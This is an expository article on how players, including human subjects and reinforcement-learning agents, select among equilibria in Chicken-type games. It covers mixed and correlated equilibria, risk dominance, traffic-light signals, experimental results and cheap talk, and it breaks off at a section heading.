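# Choosing an equilibrium in Chicken-type games among learning agents

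## What is a Chicken-type game, and why can its players not simply choose the best outcome?

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, and both fare worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest between two drivers who head straight at each other. Whoever swerves first is the "chicken", and if nobody swerves both may die. Game theorists use the game to model stand-offs in general. Bertrand Russell likened nuclear brinkmanship to it, and biologists use the same game, which they call hawk-dove, to model animals contesting territory or food. Computer scientists now put learning programs into such games to see whether and how the programs settle who gives way.

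Most real cases are milder than that of the two drivers. Suppose two cars reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each driver would like to cross while the other waits. If both wait, they lose some time, but each still has a chance of going first. A driver who waits while the other crosses has no such chance, and if both drive on, they collide. A column published by the operations-research society INFORMS (2011) described a political example, a budget impasse between two parties, as "Budget Chicken". It considered simple madness an unlikely explanation, given the high stakes and the professional staff at work on both sides. That seems right, since a collision can happen even when neither side is foolish.

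From here on the two actions are Dare and Yield, and a crash is the outcome in which both players Dare. A game counts as Chicken if each player ranks winning (Daring while the other Yields) above both yielding, both yielding above yielding alone, and yielding alone above the crash. Any numbers in that order will do. The running game has these:

| | Column player Dares | Column player Yields |
|---|---|---|
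| **Row player Dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Row player Yields** | 2, 7 | 4, 4 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's. When outcomes depend on chance, each player compares average payoffs.

The players cannot simply choose the best outcome because they disagree about which outcome is best. The row player likes the top right cell most, the column player likes the bottom left most, and neither can pick a cell alone.

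### Three equilibria

Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, starts from the requirement that players who know what a theory of rational play recommends should have no reason to do something else. So if the theory recommends one strategy to each player, the recommendations must form a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one.

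The cell in which the row player Dares and the column player Yields is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. The row player would fall from 7 to 4 by Yielding, and the column player would fall from 2 to 0 by Daring. The mirror-image cell is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both players Yield, either could go from 4 to 7 by Daring, and if both Dare and crash, either could go from 0 to 2 by Yielding. The running game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player chooses a definite action.

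Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, which means that no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore doesn't determine which player gets the payoff of 7.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise independently. Suppose the column player Dares with probability *q*. Daring then earns the row player 7(1 − *q*) on average, since it pays 7 against a yielder and nothing in a crash. Yielding earns 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which is 4 − 2*q*. If one of these is larger, the row player should take that action for certain. Only if they are equal is the row player willing to randomise:

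7 − 7*q* = 4 − 2*q*, hence *q* = 3/5.

The game is symmetric, so in this mixed equilibrium each player Dares with probability 3/5 and earns 7 × 2/5 = 2.8 on average. Both Dare and crash in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, both Yield in 16%, and exactly one Dares in the other 48%.

Daring instead of yielding gains a player 3 (7 instead of 4) if the other player yields, and loses 2 (0 instead of 2) if the other player Dares. The probability of Daring, 3/5, is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A worse crash increases the loss, so the players Dare less often. If the crash paid −10 instead of 0, the loss would be 12, each would Dare with probability 3/15 = 1/5, and they would crash in 4% of rounds. Despite the worse crash, their average payoff would rise from 2.8 to 3.6.

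Van Damme allows two interpretations of such probabilities. A player may deliberately randomise, or the 3/5 may be how confident one player is that the other will Dare. Under the second interpretation, neither driver has to randomise, and the mixed equilibrium describes two drivers who are both unsure which of them will stop.

The mixed equilibrium is wasteful, since both players would prefer the 4 they each get when both Yield. But the player who Yields in a pure equilibrium has a reason to prefer the mixed one, even though it sometimes leads to a crash, because their average payoff is 2.8 instead of 2. The same holds in every Chicken game, since yielding to an opponent who sometimes Yields gives a higher average payoff than yielding to one who never does.

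### When both players yield

Both yielding is a rather poor compromise in the running game, because the players do better by tossing a fair coin to decide who Dares. Each then expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 instead of 4. The outcome (4, 4) is Pareto-efficient among the four cells, since each of the other three is worse for at least one player, but it is no longer efficient once lotteries between cells count as outcomes.

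The coin toss is also self-enforcing, because after the coin lands, the loser still prefers 2 to a crash and the winner still prefers 7 to 4. It is a simple case of correlated equilibrium, a rule that sends the players signals, which may be linked, so that each player does best by obeying their own signal if the other obeys theirs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) connected this idea with the ordinary theory of rational belief. The coin works only if both players see it and expect each other to follow it.

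If both yielding pays 6 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, the payoff order and the two pure equilibria do not change. Both yielding now pays each player 6, compared with an average of 4.5 from the coin, and two friends would choose it if they could make a binding agreement. In a single play they cannot rely on it, because each could still get 7 by Daring against a yielder. The gain from doing so falls from 3 to 1, which changes the mixed equilibrium. Each player now independently Dares with probability 1/3, they crash in one round out of nine, and each earns an average of 14/3, or about 4.67, slightly more than with the coin.

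Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, counts a game as a social dilemma only if the pair earns more in total when both yield than when one wins and the other loses. The variant meets this condition (12 against 9) and the running game does not (8 against 9), although both have the payoff order of Chicken. So when a paper reports that agents "learn to cooperate" in Chicken, it matters which version they played. In the running game, two agents that always Yield earn less in total than they would if only one yielded.

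### Neighbouring games

Three other games often appear alongside Chicken. Puelma Touzel distinguishes two of them from Chicken by whether greed, fear, or both tempt a player away from mutual yielding. Greed is present if Daring against a player who yields gives a higher payoff than both yielding. Fear is present if a crash gives a higher payoff than yielding alone, so a player who expects the other to Dare should Dare as well.

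| Game | Greed | Fear | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | yes | no | one player Dares, the other Yields (two of these) |
| Stag Hunt | no | yes | both Yield; both Dare |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes | both Dare |

Swapping the 0 and the 2 in the running game turns it into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where yielding alone gives a player 0 and mutual Daring gives each player 2. Daring is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual Daring is the only equilibrium and the players have no equilibria to choose between. Both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both yielded, but they cannot reach it in equilibrium.

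In the Stag Hunt, the players also face more than one equilibrium, but they agree on which is better. In the version that van Damme uses, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, and one who goes for it alone gets nothing. Playing safe gives a hunter 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if both play safe. Both hunters prefer the (4, 4) equilibrium to the (2, 2) equilibrium, so the only question is whether each trusts the other enough to try for it.

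Battle of the Sexes is the game most closely related to Chicken. Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Meeting at one gives the first person a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, meeting at the other gives the reverse, and missing each other gives both 0. Each person can insist on their own favourite or give in, so the game looks much like Chicken. But it has no tolerable compromise, because the two miss each other if both give in, just as they do if both insist. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists with probability 3/4 and gets an expected payoff of 0.75, less than the 1 they would get by giving in to someone who always insists. Both players therefore prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one, which is not true in Chicken, so results from one game should not be applied to the other without checking.

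### Unequal outcomes and unequal players

The game in the running example is symmetric, meaning that it stays the same if the players swap places, yet each of its pure equilibria gives one player more than the other. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) explains that if a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of a symmetric game, the same pair with the players swapped is also an equilibrium. Symmetry therefore guarantees that every unequal equilibrium has a mirror image, but not that any pure equilibrium is equal.

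A game may also have unequal payoffs. In the unequal game, the row player's win is worth 10 instead of 7, and all other payoffs stay the same. The pure equilibria are still the two in which one player Dares and the other Yields, but they are no longer mirror images. In the mixed equilibrium, the larger prize does not make the row player Dare more often, as one might expect. The row player's probability of Daring must keep the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs have not changed, so it stays at 3/5. The column player now Dares more often, with probability 3/4, because at any lower probability the row player would Dare every time. Crashes rise to 45% of rounds, and the row player's average payoff falls from 2.8 to 2.5.

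### Why the selection criteria stall

Nash's defence of equilibrium assumed that a game has only one rational prediction, so a game with three equilibria poses a problem for it. In a 1988 book, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem with a theory meant to select one equilibrium in every game. The theory, which Van Damme reviews in detail, compares equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance, and gives precedence to payoff dominance.

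One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. In the Stag Hunt, this criterion selects the equilibrium in which both players hunt the stag. Payoff dominance cannot rank the two pure equilibria of any Chicken game, because each player prefers a different one.

Risk dominance is a way to judge which equilibrium is safer for players who know that one of the two will be played but not which. An equilibrium risk-dominates the other if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. In the running game, at the equilibrium where the row player wins, the row player would lose 3 by deviating (7 down to 4) and the column player would lose 2 (2 down to 0), so the product is 6. Where the column player wins, the losses are 2 and 3, and the product is again 6. The tie follows from the game's symmetry. Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance from a short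 list of axioms, one of which is that neither equilibrium dominates in a symmetric game where the players prefer opposite equilibria.

In the unequal game, the two wins no longer tie. The row player now loses 6 by backing down from a win (10 to 4), so the products are 6 × 2 = 12 for the row player's win and 2 × 3 = 6 for the column player's, and risk dominance picks the row player's win. The row player now does well to Dare if the column player Yields with a probability of at least 1/4, down from 2/5 in the running game, so a wider range of beliefs supports the row player's win and a narrower range supports the column player's. The column player still does well to Yield if the row player Dares with a probability of at least 3/5.

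The criterion predicts where uncertain players will end up without any agreement between them. The column player gets 2 from the selected equilibrium and would still rather have 7. The criterion selects this equilibrium only because the row player's stake in winning has grown relative to that same player's stake in avoiding a crash. It does not compare the row player's 10 with the column player's 7 on a common scale, since doubling all of one player's payoffs doubles both products and leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore cannot answer a column player who thinks equal shares are fairer or disputes that the prize is really worth 10.

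Risk dominance has some theoretical support as a prediction. Van Damme points to models of learning and evolution in which players occasionally experiment, and in which only the risk-dominant equilibrium may survive in the long run, because a larger range of starting points leads to it. The evidence from human players is weaker. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a coordination game in which payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured the same equilibrium, yet only half of the subjects chose the strategy that belonged to it. Symmetric equilibrium also has a mixed record. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 new games about dividing money. Language-model agents with instructions drawn from a theory of strategic reasoning gave the actions people took 1.38 times as much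 probability, in the average game, as a symmetric Nash equilibrium did. Few or none of those games may have resembled Chicken, so the result concerns how well equilibrium predicts people's first attempts at games in general.

The 1988 theory requires a game's solution to depend only on its mathematical structure, not on the setting in which it arises. A symmetric game must therefore have a symmetric solution, in which identical players are treated alike. Neither pure equilibrium of the running game is symmetric. When its criteria tie, the theory falls back on a "tracing procedure", a model of how players might reason their way from doubt to an equilibrium. The procedure starts with both equilibria equally likely, so each player expects the other to Dare with probability 1/2. Dare then has an expected payoff of 3.5 and Yield 3, so both plan to Dare. Each player gradually puts more weight on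 what the other is now planning and less on the initial guess. When the weight on the other's plan reaches 1/5, the risk of a crash exactly offsets the advantage of Daring. Either player might then switch to Yield, so the simple form of the procedure has no unique continuation. A refined form does, and because the players are identical, it lowers both players' probability of Daring together, from 1 to 3/5.

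That is the mixed equilibrium. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) also selects the mixed equilibrium when it applies the risk-dominance criterion to a Chicken game. The theory was built to give rational players a definite answer, but in the running example, players who follow that answer crash 36% of the time.

Harsanyi (1995) later proposed a replacement in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. It measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses this to estimate the probability of each equilibrium, and selects the most probable. But any estimate that uses only the payoffs must give two mirror-image equilibria the same probability, so the replacement cannot choose between them either.

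A less strict notion of "identical" does not remove the trouble in Chicken, because the players are plainly interchangeable and Dare and Yield are plainly different actions. The notion does need care in general, since Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2017) show that symmetries between strategies cannot be worked out separately from symmetries between players. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, swapping the two people leaves the game unchanged only if we also swap their two entertainments.

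The other option is to drop the requirement that context make no difference. Van Damme regards keeping the requirement and dropping it as coherent but incompatible positions. A theory that ignores context can select a unique equilibrium, but it must be the mixed one. If context is allowed to matter, the theory must keep both pure equilibria as possible solutions and let the circumstances of play decide between them. This second approach is more promising for preventing crashes.

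### Agents, conventions and norms

A learning agent is a player that adjusts its behaviour in response to the payoffs it has received. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error, an agent acts according to a policy, which Puelma Touzel defines as a mapping from what the agent observes to probabilities of its actions. If there is nothing to observe in the running game, a policy is a single number, the probability of Daring, and learning raises or lowers it. If the agent can also observe the other player's last move, or which end of the bridge it is on, its policy can Dare in one situation and Yield in another. Two agents with the same policy may then take different roles, which is much harder for identical strangers without such a cue.

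If many agents come to use the same cue in the same way, they have a convention, a pattern of play that each follows because it expects the others to follow it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises the standard philosophical account, David Lewis's from 1969, as saying that a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a group's coordination problem and could have been otherwise. Some groups greet by shaking hands, others by bowing or kissing on the cheek, and any of these works if everyone does the same. Giving way to the car on the right is a convention for Chicken, and giving way to the car on the left would work as well. Unlike with greetings, though, each time the rule is applied, the driver who gives way would have done better under the opposite rule.

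A norm is a rule that specifies which outcome to play for and how to respond to departures from it. Puelma Touzel uses a simpler definition, in which a norm prescribes one's own behaviour and describes what to expect from the other player. Under either definition, a single agent can hold a norm before anyone else shares it, whereas a convention needs a population. Two agents may therefore crash at the bridge because each arrives with a reasonable but conflicting norm for who should cross first.

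## What can a shared signal achieve?

A traffic light at the single-lane bridge would keep two such drivers from crashing. Suppose that whenever two cars arrive, the light shows green at one end and red at the other, and each end is equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees red expects the other car to come and so does better to wait, while a driver who sees green expects the other car to wait and so does better to go. Both therefore have reason to obey the light even if no police officer is watching.

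Like the coin toss, the light is a correlated equilibrium. In Robert Aumann's general form of the idea, from 1974, a device picks one of the game's outcomes at random, with probabilities both players know, and shows each player only their own action in that outcome. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which a player's signal reveals nothing about the other player's.

### When it pays to obey

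Let *p*(D,Y) be the probability that the device shows Dare to the row player and Yield to the column player, and define *p*(D,D), *p*(Y,D) and *p*(Y,Y) in the same way, with the row player's action first. Suppose the row player in the running game sees Dare and expects the column player to obey. If the column player has seen Yield, obeying earns 7 instead of 4, a gain of 3. If the column player has also seen Dare, obeying earns 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. Obeying therefore pays if

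3 *p*(D,Y) ≥ 2 *p*(D,D).

If the row player sees Yield, obeying gains 2 against a column player who Dares and gives up 3 against one who Yields, so the condition is

2 *p*(Y,D) ≥ 3 *p*(Y,Y).

The column player's conditions are the same with the roles exchanged: 3 *p*(Y,D) ≥ 2 *p*(D,D) and 2 *p*(D,Y) ≥ 3 *p*(Y,Y).

For the fair coin, *p*(D,Y) and *p*(Y,D) are both 1/2 and the other two probabilities are zero. The left-hand sides are then 1.5 and 1 and the right-hand sides are zero, so both players obey. Each expects a payoff of 4.5, compared with 2.8 in the mixed equilibrium, and they never crash.

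An unfair coin also satisfies the obedience conditions. If the row player gets the green light nine times in ten, the row player averages 6.5 and the column player 2.5. The column player would get more in the mixed equilibrium, but when the light is red, stopping is still better than crashing. The obedience conditions therefore don't determine which light to install, and the players may disagree about that as much as they disagreed about who should cross.

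Some signaling devices are bad for everyone even though obeying them is a best reply. Suppose both players see Dare in 3/7 of rounds, and in the rest a fair coin decides which player sees Dare and which sees the signal to yield. A player who sees Dare is then indifferent between the two actions, so obeying is still a best reply. The players crash in 43% of rounds and receive an average payoff of only 2.57 each.

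### Why some signals must be private

In the variant where both yielding pays 6, the coin still gives each player 4.5, but the mixed equilibrium gives 4.67. A device can beat both if it sometimes has both players yield. Suppose a third party draws at random from three cards, one for each outcome without a crash, and privately tells each player only that player's own action. A player told to Dare knows that the other was told to Yield, so Daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. A player told to Yield knows only that the other is equally likely to Dare or Yield, so yielding earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average and Daring would earn (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each expects (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

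Drawing the both-yield card more often raises the average payoff further, until players have reason to disobey. Let *y* be the card's probability, with the remainder split evenly between the two wins, so that each player expects 4.5 + 1.5*y*. A player who hears Yield but Dares gains 1 if the other also heard Yield and loses 2 if the other heard Dare. Players therefore have no reason to disobey only if *y* ≤ 2 × (1 − *y*)/2, or *y* ≤ 1/2. At *y* = 1/2 each player expects 5.25, the most that any symmetric device can give in this game. For a player who hears Yield, the other then yields two times in three, and either action has an expected payoff of 14/3. If *y* rises to 0.6, the other yields three times in four. Daring then earns 5.25 on average and yielding 5, so a player who hears Yield would disobey.

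The signals must be private because each player yields only if the other might Dare. If both could see a card telling them both to yield, each would expect the other to yield and would choose Dare to get 7 instead of 6. With a public signal, the players must play an ordinary Nash equilibrium after every signal, which limits equal average payoffs to at most 4.67 each in this variant.

In the running game, private signals do no better than a plain coin flip. Players won't follow the three-card hat, because a player told to Yield gets an average of 3 by obeying and 3.5 by Daring. They would follow a device that had both players yield up to a quarter of the time, but the total payoff is lower when both yield than when one Dares and the other Yields, so the plain coin is the best symmetric device.

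### Do people follow recommendations?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested the theory on 192 people, mostly undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In their Chicken game, players earned 0 each if both Dared and 7 each if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. In the mixed equilibrium, players Dare with probability 2/5 and earn 5.4 on average. Each person played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents, for real money. The experimenters told everyone the probabilities behind the recommendations and that following them was optional. They tested four recommendation devices, each on a different group of 48 people.

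| Recommended outcomes | Dare followed | Yield followed | Average payoff if all obey | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: one Dares, the other Yields | 57% | 78% | 6.00 | 5.65 |
| Three-card hat, no crash | 74% | 73% | 6.33 | 5.44 |
| Coin in 80% of rounds, crash in 20% | 48% | 63% | 4.80 | 5.18 |
| Both yield in 80% of rounds, coin in 20% | 51% | 61% | 6.80 | 5.35 |

People who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would still match 40% of the Dare signals and 60% of the Yield signals by chance. People followed the coin and the hat clearly more often than that, but the other two devices hardly more often. The device that usually has both players yield would give the highest payoffs if everyone obeyed, but it breaks the obedience conditions, and by its last five rounds people followed only 54% of its Yield signals. The device with crashes satisfies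 the conditions, but people were right to neglect it because they earned more than they would have if everyone had obeyed. Being a correlated equilibrium is therefore not enough to make people follow a device, which must also give them higher payoffs than they would get without one.

Earnings rose only modestly, even with the good devices. People earned an average of 5.39 without recommendations. The coin raised this to 5.65, less than half of the possible improvement, and cut crashes from 16% of rounds to 11%. The differences in earnings between the four devices were not statistically significant.

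Part of the disobedience seems to come from doubt about the other player. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, found people reluctant to follow certain recommendations in a game of Chicken. As Duffy and Feltovich describe that game, a crash paid each player 3 and both yielding paid each 39. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The device told both players to yield a quarter of the time and otherwise told just one to yield, choosing each equally often. If both obeyed, they would average 31.1 each, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium. People followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. With those payoffs, a player told to yield expects exactly 21 from either action, so a small doubt about the partner could change the choice.

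People might also have disobeyed because they disliked seeing a partner earn five times as much as they did. To separate this explanation from doubt about whether the partner would obey, Cason and Sharma replaced the partner with a robot that always did. People then followed the recommendations, but the robot had also removed the inequality between people. In a further treatment, another person received the robot's earnings, which restored the inequality but not the doubt. People still followed the recommendations, which suggests that doubt had caused the disobedience.

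How much a player loses by disobeying matters too. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, chose payoffs so that following either the coin or the three-card hat earns an average of 14. Each player got 2 in a crash and 14 if both yielded. If only one yielded, that player got 11 and the other got 17. Among 96 people, those with the coin followed 88% of Yield signals and those with the hat 75%. Someone who disobeys a Yield signal from the coin will crash if the other player obeys, and loses 9. With the hat, the other player may be yielding too, so the average loss is only 3.

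People followed 69% of Dare signals with the coin and 65% with the hat, in both cases less often than they followed Yield signals. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players who disobey are trying to reach the outcome in which both yield. That would fit the coin results in the Pittsburgh experiment, where both players yielded in almost a third of rounds although the coin never gave both players a Yield signal.

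### Unequal payoffs and home-made devices

Unequal payoffs can make people less willing to follow a recommendation, and the robot experiment does not rule this out. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) imagine a traffic light next to a chemical plant, where the driver who stops has to breathe the stench until the light changes. The worse the smell, the more tempting it is to jump the light. They tested this in six versions of Battle of the Sexes, using a coin toss to decide which player's favourite outcome to recommend. People nearly always followed a recommendation in their own favour. They followed an unfavourable one less often when the gap between the two payoffs was larger, and when they had less to lose by refusing.

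In the model behind the experiment, a player loses α units of satisfaction for every unit by which the other player is ahead. Refusing leaves both players with 0, so a player offered *n* while the other gets *M* obeys only if *n* is at least α(*M* − *n*). In the running game, a player who yields to a Dare gets 2 while the other gets 7, so the player would obey only if α is at most 0.4. In the unequal game, a column player who yields gets 2 while the row player gets 10, and the limit falls to 0.25. If the result carries over from Battle of the Sexes, the row player's larger prize makes the column player more likely to refuse, even though the column player's own payoffs have not changed and the ordinary obedience conditions still hold.

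Someone also has to design the device. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) had people design devices for robot players that obey only when it serves their own payoffs. Participants earned money only if the robots would follow all of a device's recommendations, and they earned more when the worse-off robot did better. With five attempts per game, 93% and 96% of participants found a device that the robots obeyed in two versions of Chicken, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. In Battle of the Sexes, where the best device is a fair coin, 79% found it. Early designs for Chicken put too much probability on both robots yielding. By the final attempt, participants on the whole put less probability on that outcome than they could have, so they apparently understood the temptation to disobey but misjudged its size.

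### Simulated agents

Human subjects know the probabilities and can reason about them. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy asked whether simulated agents could learn to follow recommendations without that knowledge. Each agent has 180 strategies. A strategy consists of a probability of following the recommendation, plus one fixed action for odd rounds and one for even rounds, used when the agent does not follow it. The agent learns by making small random changes to its strategies and calculating what each would have earned over the last two rounds, given what the other player did. It then compares strategies in random pairs and keeps the better of each pair. It plays one of the remaining strategies, and is more likely to choose those that would have earned more.

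The simulations copied the designs of the Pittsburgh experiment and an experiment on Battle of the Sexes, with 500 runs for each treatment. Arifovic and colleagues conclude that their agents can learn correlated equilibria in a way that approximates human learning well. The agents did not need a long memory, unlike the regret-based learning rules that can reach correlated equilibria without an outside signal. However, the setup helped them by fixing the signal's meaning before learning began, since an agent could follow a recommendation or ignore it but had no strategy for consistently doing the opposite.

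### Norms as ways of reading signals

Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, treat social norms as collections of beliefs, or superstitions, about events that have no meaning of their own. People can still read such an event as prescribing what they should do and as a sign of what others will do. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a news item about the work, Morsky says that such beliefs "become real because everybody actually follows them".

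Puelma Touzel restates the theory in reinforcement learning terms. In this version, a norm's prescription and description each assign an action to every signal. Two signals and two actions give four possible prescriptions and four possible descriptions, and so 16 norms.

It is rational to hold a norm if the action it prescribes is a best reply to the behavior it describes in others. The norm "always Dare, and expect others always to Yield" is rational in this sense, but when two people who hold it meet, they both Dare and crash, though each expected the other to Yield. A norm is self-consistent if its prescription is also a best reply to another player who follows the same prescription. "Go on green, stop on red, and expect others to do likewise" is self-consistent when the signals satisfy the obedience conditions. Morsky and Akçay prove that only self-consistent norms can be evolutionarily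 stable. A norm is evolutionarily stable, roughly, if a few people who hold another norm cannot displace it.

The theory also gives a general limit on mutual yielding. Let *L* be the gain from Daring against a yielder, divided by the loss from crashing instead of yielding alone. If a device never recommends a crash and treats the players alike, the probability that it tells both to Yield can be at most 1/(1 + 2*L*). In the variant, *L* is 1/2 and the limit is 1/2, as before. In the running game, *L* is 3/2 and the limit is 1/4. The limit in the Pittsburgh game is 3/7, so the device that had both players yield in 80% of rounds could not be an equilibrium. Cason and Sharma's device told both players to Yield with probability 1/4, which was exactly the limit for its game.

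Greater temptation therefore leaves less room for mutual yielding, but it can make the signal more valuable. If the win in the variant rises from 7 to 10 for both players, *L* becomes 2, and both players can yield in at most a fifth of rounds. The best device then gives each player an average payoff of 6. Without it, in the mixed equilibrium, each would Dare two times in three and average 3.33. The device's payoff is thus 1.8 times that of the mixed equilibrium, compared with 1.125 times in the original variant.

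### Where does the shared reading come from?

A serious objection is that this assumes what it needs to explain, since both players must already see linked signals and read them in the same way. Suppose one driver stops on red and the other stops on green. When the first has red and the second has green, both stop. When the colours are the other way round, both go and crash. In the running game each driver then averages 2, which is worse than the 2.8 they would get with no light. The players may also never agree on a reading, because ignoring the light is an equilibrium too if neither expects the other to heed it. *Coordination via correlation* makes the general point that a device makes better equilibria possible but also makes the coordination problem harder, because there are more equilibria to choose from.

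Gintis argues in *Social norms as choreography* that a society's culture supplies the common beliefs players need. This is plausible for drivers who grew up with traffic lights. But it assumes an earlier agreement without explaining how it arose, and it offers little to players from different cultures or to newly built agents with no culture.

Puelma Touzel models a population in which a norm gains followers when it earns more than the average. In the variant, when the probability that both players see red is at its limit of one half, almost every starting mixture ends with everyone stopping on red. When that probability falls to one fifth, a substantial share of starting mixtures ends with everyone stopping on green. People who go on red crash when both players see red, so their norm loses followers when double reds are frequent. A plain coin never produces a double red, and it gives neither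 norm an advantage. The population can still settle on either norm, depending on its starting mixture.

In an extension of the model, agents coordinate without an outside signal by taking their signals from the actions that pairs of agents played in the previous round. A population that already follows such signals will keep doing so, but Puelma Touzel builds this stability into the set-up and does not show how a disordered population would start following them.

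All of these processes need many encounters. Two strangers who meet once at a bridge without a traffic light cannot wait for a population to settle on how to read a signal. If both noticed who arrived first, they may treat that as the signal. Otherwise, they could try to generate a shared coin flip by exchanging messages.

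## Does talking before the game lead to an efficient outcome?

If the two drivers at the bridge have radios, either can announce "I'm coming across" or "after you", but neither message directly affects the payoffs or binds the sender. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, adds that nobody can punish a lie afterwards, so players care about a message only for the information in it.

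Talk can change what people do even when the messages themselves don't affect payoffs. If one driver says "I'm coming across" and the other believes it, the listener does best to wait and the speaker does best to cross. But there is always another equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker might as well pick words at random, so talk can't guarantee an efficient outcome. Crawford describes an old conjecture that players who talk for long enough will reach an agreement that is self-enforcing and efficient. In Chicken, whether this is right depends on what the messages are about.

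### Claims about what one will do

In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, with payoffs like those in Battle of the Sexes. Before choosing, the firms simultaneously announce what they intend to do. If the announcements form an equilibrium, both firms believe them and carry them out; otherwise, they ignore them and play the mixed equilibrium. Because the firms start in identical roles, Farrell assumes that both choose their announcements with the same probabilities.

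In one version of Battle of the Sexes, a player gets 3 if the pair meets at that player's favourite entertainment, 2 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. Without talk, each player in the mixed equilibrium insists on their own favourite with probability 3/5 and expects 1.2. The table shows a player's payoff for each pair of claims in this game and in the running game, where the mixed equilibrium gives each player 2.8.

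| Game | Own claim | Other claims to insist or Dare | Other claims to give in or Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Insist | 1.2 | 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Give in | 2 | 1.2 |
| Running game | Dare | 2.8 | 7 |
| Running game | Yield | 2 | 2.8 |

In Battle of the Sexes, neither claim is always better. If the other player claims to insist with probability *q*, claiming to insist earns 1.2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) and claiming to give in earns 2*q* + 1.2(1 − *q*). A player is willing to randomise if the two are equal:

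3 − 1.8*q* = 1.2 + 0.8*q*, hence *q* = 9/13.

With talk, each player expects a payoff of 1.2 + 0.8 × 9/13, or about 1.75, compared with 1.2 without it. The players' claims are compatible in 43% of cases. When the claims conflict, the players still meet by chance 48% of the time, so they meet in about 70% of all cases.

A second round of claims helps because a clash in the first round now leads to another try, worth 1.75, instead of to the mixed equilibrium. The expected payoff rises to 1.96 with two rounds and to just under 2 with three. More rounds never raise it above 2, because nobody would claim to give in for a payoff of 2 if a clash were worth more. A fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average. Farrell concludes that talk of this kind can't achieve complete coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

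Talking before the running game doesn't improve the outcome. Compared with claiming to Yield, claiming to Dare earns a player 7 instead of 2.8 if the other player claims to Yield, and 2.8 instead of 2 if the other player claims to Dare. Both players therefore claim to Dare, their claims conflict, and each expects 2.8, the same as without talking. More rounds of talk don't help, because the last round doesn't change what the players expect to earn, so the round before it has the same payoffs. The result is also the same if two players who both claim to Yield then do so and get 4 each, because either could have earned 7 by claiming to Dare.

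In Battle of the Sexes, a player does worse when both yield than when yielding alone. The mixed equilibrium, which is the fallback if talk fails, therefore has a payoff below the 2 a player gets from yielding alone, so it is worth yielding in advance. In Chicken, a player by definition does better when both yield than when yielding alone, so the mixed equilibrium always has a higher payoff than yielding alone. Claims that work in Farrell's way therefore have no benefit in any Chicken game.

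In *Notes on Item 30*, Rasmusen (2001) calls the corresponding assumption in Farrell's market crucial. A firm that stays out must earn more when its rival enters than when neither does, although one would normally expect it to earn zero either way. Rasmusen suggests that the assumption would hold, for example, if the firms also competed in another market and entering this one raised the rival's costs there.

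### When only one player can speak

If only one driver has a radio, the drivers can't make conflicting claims. Crawford reports a later model by Farrell in which one player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe the suggestion if it would be rational for all to follow it. The speaker gets the highest payoff that rational play allows them, provided some equilibrium gives that payoff. In the running game that payoff is 7. One-way talk then leads to an efficient outcome, though the players may disagree about who should have the radio.

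Gary Charness calls a message self-signaling if the speaker wants to convey it only when it is true, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. Announcements in Battle of the Sexes are self-signaling. A player who plans to give in wants the other player to insist, and so has no reason to announce a plan to insist.

In Chicken, announcing "I will Dare" (cross) reveals little about the speaker's plans, because a driver who secretly plans to wait would say the same thing. Both kinds of driver want the other to wait. The one who plans to wait gets 4 if the other also waits and only 2 if the other crosses. The announcement is credible only in the weaker sense that if the listener believes it and waits, the speaker will want to carry it out. In Farrell's model, that is enough for the listener to believe the announcement, but a sceptical listener may not.

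### Making a coin toss out of messages

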